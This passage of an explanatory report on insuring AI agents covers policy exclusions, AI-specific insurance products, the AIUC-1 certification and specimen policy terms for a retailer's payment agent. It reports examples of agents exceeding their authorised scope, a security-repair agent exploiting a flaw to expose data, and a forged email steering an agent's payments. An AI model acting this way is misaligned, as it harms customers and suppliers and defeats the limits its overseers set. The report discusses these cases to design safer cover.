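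One objection is that any promise of public help encourages developers to take more risk. Trout and colleagues answer that the government is already exposed, because it could not credibly refuse to help after a disaster, and that it currently charges nothing for this implicit backing. But a premium would remove that subsidy only if it were set at about the right level. If an AI catastrophe would cost the government $100 billion, a fair premium is $2 billion a year if the annual odds are one in 50, and $20 million if they are one in 5,000. No claims record exists to show which estimate is closer.

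## Writing the policy terms and revising them when the model changes

No government backstop or developers' mutual for AI exists yet, so insurers limit their exposure mainly through policy wording. In late 2026, most policies still don't mention AI, a growing number exclude it, and a few explicitly cover it.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' wording still neither explicitly covers nor excludes AI, which leaves room for disputes over which of a business's policies should pay. A business with this "silent" cover may not learn whether it is insured until it has a claim.

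Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add a ready-made exclusion to their general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most of them build on, offers three versions, which Jergler (2026) describes in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*:

| Form | Harm it excludes when generative AI is the source |
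|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

These exclusion forms would remove little of the retailer's coverage, because general liability insurance pays for injury, damage and defamation, and a double charge is none of these. They would matter if the agent defamed a customer, for example by writing to her bank and falsely accusing her of fraud. For ordinary payment errors, the retailer needs errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers financial losses from mistakes in a business's work.

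Some insurers have gone further, including W. R. Berkley, which has filed an "absolute" exclusion that applies to E&O policies as well as to cover for directors. Leung and colleagues compared the public wording with their list of 55 AI threats and judged that Berkley's form clearly excluded 39 of them, while the ISO form clearly excluded only three. They warn that a court could read the ISO form much more broadly.

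Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects the words "arising out of" to produce a new generation of coverage disputes. Suppose a clerk asks a chatbot to summarise a complaint, misreads the summary and sends a defamatory reply. The clerk wrote the reply herself, but an insurer could still argue that the harm arose out of AI.

*AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions were in force across 49 states by mid-2026. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to underwriters, told Hinton that an insurer may file an exclusion without applying it. The count is therefore better evidence of what insurers are preparing to do than of how many businesses have lost cover. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), no product from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer replaces the cover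 that the exclusions remove.

A business can also lose cover without any visible exclusion. The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, warns that insurers may instead narrow a definition or revise a base form. Each of the business's policies may then leave out a different part of the same loss.

### Cyber policies that assume an attacker

Most cyber policies pay for losses from a security event, such as an intruder copying customer records. An AI agent can cause a similar loss using access its owner deliberately gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives the example of an agent that a company lets into its network to repair security flaws. If the agent instead exploits a flaw and exposes private data, there is no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access.

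MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their policy wording. Most are clarifying that existing cover still applies when AI is involved, but Claims Journal reports that some are discussing exclusions for a model failure that hits many companies at once. Some may also decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed isn't a cyber event. That would exclude most of the retailer's errors from cyber cover, since they involve no intruder.

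Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. In 329 of them, she judged that no standard cyber control would have helped, because controls such as login checks can't establish whether an authorised decision was correct. She has a commercial interest in that finding, and news reports may favour unusual incidents. But it fits the retailer's case, where good passwords wouldn't stop the agent from charging the wrong card.

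### Policies that cover AI by name

Insurers disagree about whether AI needs its own policy. In December, the cyber insurer Coalition announced additions to its existing cyber and technology policies (Insurance Journal, *Markets/Coverages*, 2026). One confirms that a business is covered if its AI's output makes it liable while it provides technology services. The retailer sells goods, so this addition might not cover its refunds. Similarly, CFC has added AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, 2026).

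Cowbell took the other approach in November 2026, with a separate policy for small and medium-sized US businesses. Its trigger is an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope or acting without a required approval. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one of Cowbell's examples, in which an agent misreads approval records and pays for duplicate and cancelled orders. A supplier then goes into liquidation and can't return the money. The policy can cover the business's own losses as well as claims from others. Cowbell assesses how well the business can observe its agents, how much autonomy they have and who governs them, but it has not announced a limit or price.

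Armilla, whose policies are backed by Lloyd's underwriters, offers up to $25 million in cover per insured business and $5 million per model. It lists cover for financial losses from hallucination, drift or measurable underperformance, and for agents' mistakes, including failing to pass a case to a human. The per-model limit matters to a business that runs several agents on one model, because a single fault could affect them all.

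The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its cover to a certificate called AIUC-1, and Leung and colleagues list the cover's limit as $50 million. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's prices would reflect how safe the tested system is. Its best-known customer is ElevenLabs, which supplies voice agents for customer service and sales. ElevenLabs cites wrong information given to a customer as an example of what businesses can now insure against, but its announcement doesn't include the price, limit, insurer's name or policy wording.

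### What the AIUC-1 certificate shows

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* describes four stages of certification that usually take four to eight weeks. AIUC identifies gaps, the business fixes them, AIUC attacks the live system with thousands of simulated cases, and an auditor decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests every quarter and a full audit every year.

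ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The company says the tests confirmed that the agents were robust, but it does not report how many they failed. Even if they failed none and every test resembled an ordinary action, the result would show only that the error rate was below about one in 1,900. At that rate, the retailer's 3,000,000 actions a year could include about 1,500 harmful errors, compared with 30 in the example. The tests are also adversarial, so they are a poor guide to ordinary error rates.

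AIUC created the standard, runs the technical tests, accredits the auditors and arranges the insurance, which limits the certificate's independence. ElevenLabs, where Limebear works, also helps shape the requirements for voice agents. An insurer that pays claims has a reason to want strict tests, but a company that arranges policies for other insurers has less reason to want them unless its own pay depends on the claims.

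A certified platform also doesn't make every agent built on it safe. ElevenLabs says its customers start with up to 75% of the requirements met, and one customer certified a property-enquiry agent with under two hours of engineering time. But much of the retailer's risk comes from its own refund limit and limited review, which no platform supplier controls.

No published claims record yet shows that certified agents cause fewer losses, and no one outside these companies knows how readily they pay claims. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public material named it, and they caution that the contracts may cover less. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for AIUC, concede that the products are expensive, in short supply and often narrow. That admission deserves some weight because it runs against the company's interest.

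### Defining the job and the permissions

The policy first has to state which agent it covers and what that agent may do. Otherwise, an insurer that priced routine refunds could end up covering a system that negotiates contracts. Business Quarter's *Redberry launches liability insurance for AI agents* (2026) describes a British policy that prices each deployment by its assessed risk. The ISO definition of generative AI would be a poor basis for such cover, because it includes both a chatbot that drafts text and an agent that moves money.

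A narrow definition gives the buyer less flexibility. If the retailer wants the agent to start ordering stock, it has to ask the insurer first. An agent that a manager set up without telling anyone would not be covered.

Careless drafting could remove cover when the retailer needs it. If the policy covers only actions within the agent's permissions, an agent that ignores them is uninsured. Under Cowbell's trigger, exceeding authorised scope is instead a reason to pay. The contract should therefore distinguish between managers who widen the permissions and an agent that breaks them. The insurer can then refuse to cover the managers' decision at the old price but still cover the agent's misbehaviour.

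An insurer can also make limits on the agent's permissions a condition of cover. Trout and colleagues mention a "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, see private data, and make important changes or contact outsiders. The retailer's agent does all three, since it reads customers' emails, sees their orders and sends money. To comply, the retailer might have one agent read the emails and pass only an order number and a request type to another, which would make it harder for a forged email to direct a payment. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that expressly covered or excluded losses from a closely related combination of permissions, so at present the retailer may get no discount for the safer design.

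### Capping what one action can cost

A cap on each payment limits the severity of losses. A clerk has to approve anything larger, which takes up the buyer's time, and some suppliers will wait longer for their money.

The policy should require the payment system to enforce the cap and count split payments together. The cap doesn't limit losses from payments the agent fails to make, so the insurer also needs a limit on the total.

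Disputes arise when a payment gets past the cap. Suppose a software fault lets the agent send $30,000 to the wrong supplier. The insurer could refuse the whole claim because the retailer broke a condition, or pay as if the loss had been $20,000, the amount of the cap. The second option is fairer if the retailer had installed and tested the cap, because the insurer had already accepted a risk of that size.

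### Retentions, limits and the meaning of one loss

A retention gives the retailer a reason to keep running its checks, but a fixed retention can lead to disputes over how many claims there were. Suppose one fault overcharges 1,000 customers by $100 each, and the retailer pays the first $5,000 of every claim. The insurer pays $95,000 if the overcharges count as one claim and nothing if they count as 1,000 separate claims.

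If the policy limited the payout on each claim, the two sides would swap positions, since the retailer would want many separate claims and the insurer only one. Insurers fought over billions of dollars after the 2001 attacks because contracts didn't settle whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues point out that courts often look at whether losses were close in time and place, which means little for software. They suggest settling the question in the policy, for example by stating whether errors traced to one bad dataset count as one claim.

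The retailer's insurer can avoid most of this argument by having the retailer keep half of every loss. The insurer then pays $50,000 for the overcharges whether they count as one claim or 1,000. Limiting the year's total payments, instead of the payment on each claim, has the same effect. But the retailer also keeps half of a very large loss, and one bad month could use up the year's cover.

The two sides should share legal costs in the same proportion, so that the insurer still has a reason to contest weak claims.

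### Requiring logs and human approval

Logs make it possible to check whether the other terms were met. A useful log records the model version, the instructions the agent was following, what it read and every tool it used. Trout and colleagues note that an insurer's claims staff could then compare what the business did with what it had promised. However, the business has to store sensitive data securely, and it may also be creating evidence that its own customers could use in claims against it.

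The retailer's insurer could also require human approval of every payment above a threshold, but the $105,000-a-year review of disputed supplier invoices described earlier would be better targeted.

A clause that requires approval may fail because a two-second click satisfies it. The insurer would argue that no real review took place, and the retailer would reply that the contract required only approval. The two parties can more easily agree in advance on a minimum score for the reviewer in tests with planted errors, where the reviewer sees the order and the supplier's bank details.

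The penalty for a broken condition also needs limits. A retailer that loses one day's logs in March shouldn't lose cover for an unrelated error in October. A workable clause would apply only if the missing record is relevant to the loss, and would then presume the facts against whoever had to keep the record.

### When nobody can prove whether the model was at fault

Because many businesses rely on a few suppliers, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the supplier's model. The buyer pays a lower premium but loses cover for some of the largest losses, which are also the ones it can do least to prevent. It may not be able to recover those losses from the supplier either, if their contract limits reimbursement to a year's fees.

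The exclusion is easy to write but hard to apply. Suppose the retailer told its agent to pay urgent invoices within an hour, and the agent pays a forged one. The model may have misread the invoice, but the retailer's instruction may also have contributed to the loss. Trout and colleagues suggest testing the supplier's model on the same input without the retailer's instructions or tools, and reviewing the retailer's data and settings separately.

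Even a careful test may not show whether the model or the rest of the retailer's system caused the loss. If the model alone accepts the forgery in three attempts out of ten and the full system accepts it in seven, both contributed. The supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model by the time anyone investigates, and methods for tracing a failure through logs often pick the wrong step. US courts generally require an insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so an insurer that can't prove the cause may have to pay for a risk it didn't charge for. If the policy instead made the retailer prove that the model was not at fault, the cover could be almost worthless.

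A better clause would depend on events both sides can observe. The insurer is mainly worried about a fault that affects many customers. The policy could therefore define a "shared failure" as one where the supplier withdraws or corrects the model version because of the fault, or where at least ten policyholders report the same fault within 30 days. Nobody would then have to explain why this particular agent went wrong. The definition of "the same fault" would still be somewhat ambiguous, and the insurer might have to wait a month to know which limit applies.

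A lower limit for shared failures, called a sublimit, also leaves less money in dispute than an exclusion. Suppose the retailer loses $1 million and the insurer's half is $500,000. If the policy excludes shared failures, the insurer owes either $500,000 or nothing, depending on whether a shared failure caused the loss. With a $250,000 sublimit, the insurer owes at least $250,000 in either case, and only the remaining $250,000 depends on the cause.

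With the illustrative 1% yearly chance of a shared failure, the sublimit's $250,000 of cover costs the insurer $2,500 a year in expected claims. Holding enough money to pay every customer at once adds about $27,000, at the capital cost used earlier. Some retailers would reasonably decline to pay $29,000 for this cover.

### Charging by use

A metered premium rises with the amount of work the agent does, so the insurer doesn't have to guess the year's volume in advance. Trout and colleagues would like model suppliers to provide the data, including how often an agent makes payments and whether its content filters are on. The buyer's bill is less predictable, and more outsiders can see how the buyer runs its business.

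The way an insurer measures usage affects behaviour. Charging by the amount of text a model processes would make cover more expensive for an agent that checks its own work, because checking uses more text. Charging by action avoids this, but the contract has to define an action. A single refund might involve an order search, a stock check, a payment and an email, which could count as one action or four. Separate rates for messages, refunds and supplier payments would fit the risk better, though two sets of records may then disagree.

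### Changing the price when the risk changes

A business can make its agent much riskier overnight without changing its volume, for example by raising a payment limit. Insurers have four main ways to respond, and the retailer's upgrade shows how they differ. Suppose the retailer upgrades three months into an annual policy with full cover, priced for the weaker model at $50,000 a year. Expected losses over the remaining nine months are $270,000.

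| Method | What it detects | Expected shortfall in premium |
|---|---|---|
| Annual renewal | Nothing until the year ends | $232,500 |
| Metered premium at the old 5 cents an action | Extra work, but not lighter review or higher limits | $157,500 |
| Quarterly review of the whole deployment | Any change, up to three months late | Up to $77,500 |
| Notice before a change | Whatever the retailer knows about and reports | None if the insurer reprices at once |

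A quarterly test of the model alone would increase the insurer's shortfall. The test would show that the error rate had fallen fivefold, and the insurer might cut the price from 5 cents an action to 1 cent. The insurer would then collect $22,500 against $270,000 of expected losses. The retest must therefore also cover the agent's permissions, the size of its payments and how well people check them.

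One weakness of a duty to give notice is that suppliers update models frequently, and the retailer may not know. If it had to report every small revision, it would either flood the insurer with notices or stop sending them. It makes more sense for the retailer to report what its managers decide, such as a new tool, a higher limit or fewer reviewers, and for the insurer to get the model version from an automatic feed.

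The insurer also has to respond quickly, or the retailer will delay a useful security update while it waits for permission. The policy could insure a new model version for 30 days at half the usual coverage limit while the insurer tests it. If the new price is too high, the retailer could return to the old version or settings. The insurer should cut prices as well as raise them, since a business that gets a discount for lowering its limits has more reason to report changes.

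Some businesses will still fail to report changes. The insurer could cancel the policy, but injured customers might then go unpaid. It could instead reduce each payment in proportion to the missing premium. Suppose a retailer keeps half of every loss and pays 2 cents an action to insure the other half, then secretly stops reviewing invoices. The correct price without reviews would be 6 cents, so the retailer has paid a third of the premium it owes. On $360,000 of losses, the insurer would therefore pay $60,000 instead of $180,000. The retailer would bear the other $300,000, far more than it saved on reviews. This works only if the insurer discovers the change when it investigates claims.

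### Specimen terms for the retailer

These illustrative terms assume that the invoice reviews bring the catch rate to 80%, which leaves $120,000 of expected losses a year, and that victims can prove all of those losses.

| Term | Specimen wording in brief |
|---|---|
| Insured role | One named agent that answers customers, issues refunds and pays existing suppliers |
| Cover | Financial loss to customers and suppliers from the agent's errors, including when it exceeds its permissions, whether they sue for negligence or breach of contract |
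| Caps | $2,000 per refund and $20,000 per invoice, enforced by the payment system; payments on the same order or invoice count together |
| Retention | The retailer pays half of every loss and half of the legal costs |
| Limits | The insurer pays at most $1 million a year, including at most $250,000 for shared failures |
| Human approval | A clerk approves every disputed invoice and every change to a supplier's bank details |
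| Logs | The retailer keeps inputs, instructions, tool calls, approvals and model versions for three years |
| Premium | 3 cents an action before expenses: 2 cents for ordinary losses and 1 cent for shared failures |
| Changes | Notice before any new tool, higher cap or reduced review; new model versions have 30 days' cover at half the limits |
| Retesting | Planted-error tests and a review of permissions every quarter |
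| Unreported changes | The insurer reduces payments in proportion to the missing premium |
| Disputes over cause | The full limit applies unless the supplier's correction or ten matching reports show a shared failure |

At 3,000,000 actions, the premium is $90,000 a year. The retailer also spends $105,000 on invoice reviews and expects to pay $60,000 for its half of the losses. The reviews save it $120,000 a year on its half alone, so it has a reason to keep doing them.

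If the forged email described earlier cost 40 suppliers $7,000 each, the insurer would owe half of the $280,000 total, or $140,000. Under these terms the payout is the same whether there was one loss or 40, whereas a fixed retention of $10,000 per claim could have left the retailer with nothing. Because $140,000 is below both limits, no one needs to establish whether the model or the retailer's instructions were at fault before the claim is paid. The insurer would still want to know before setting the next quarter's price, since the same email might work again.
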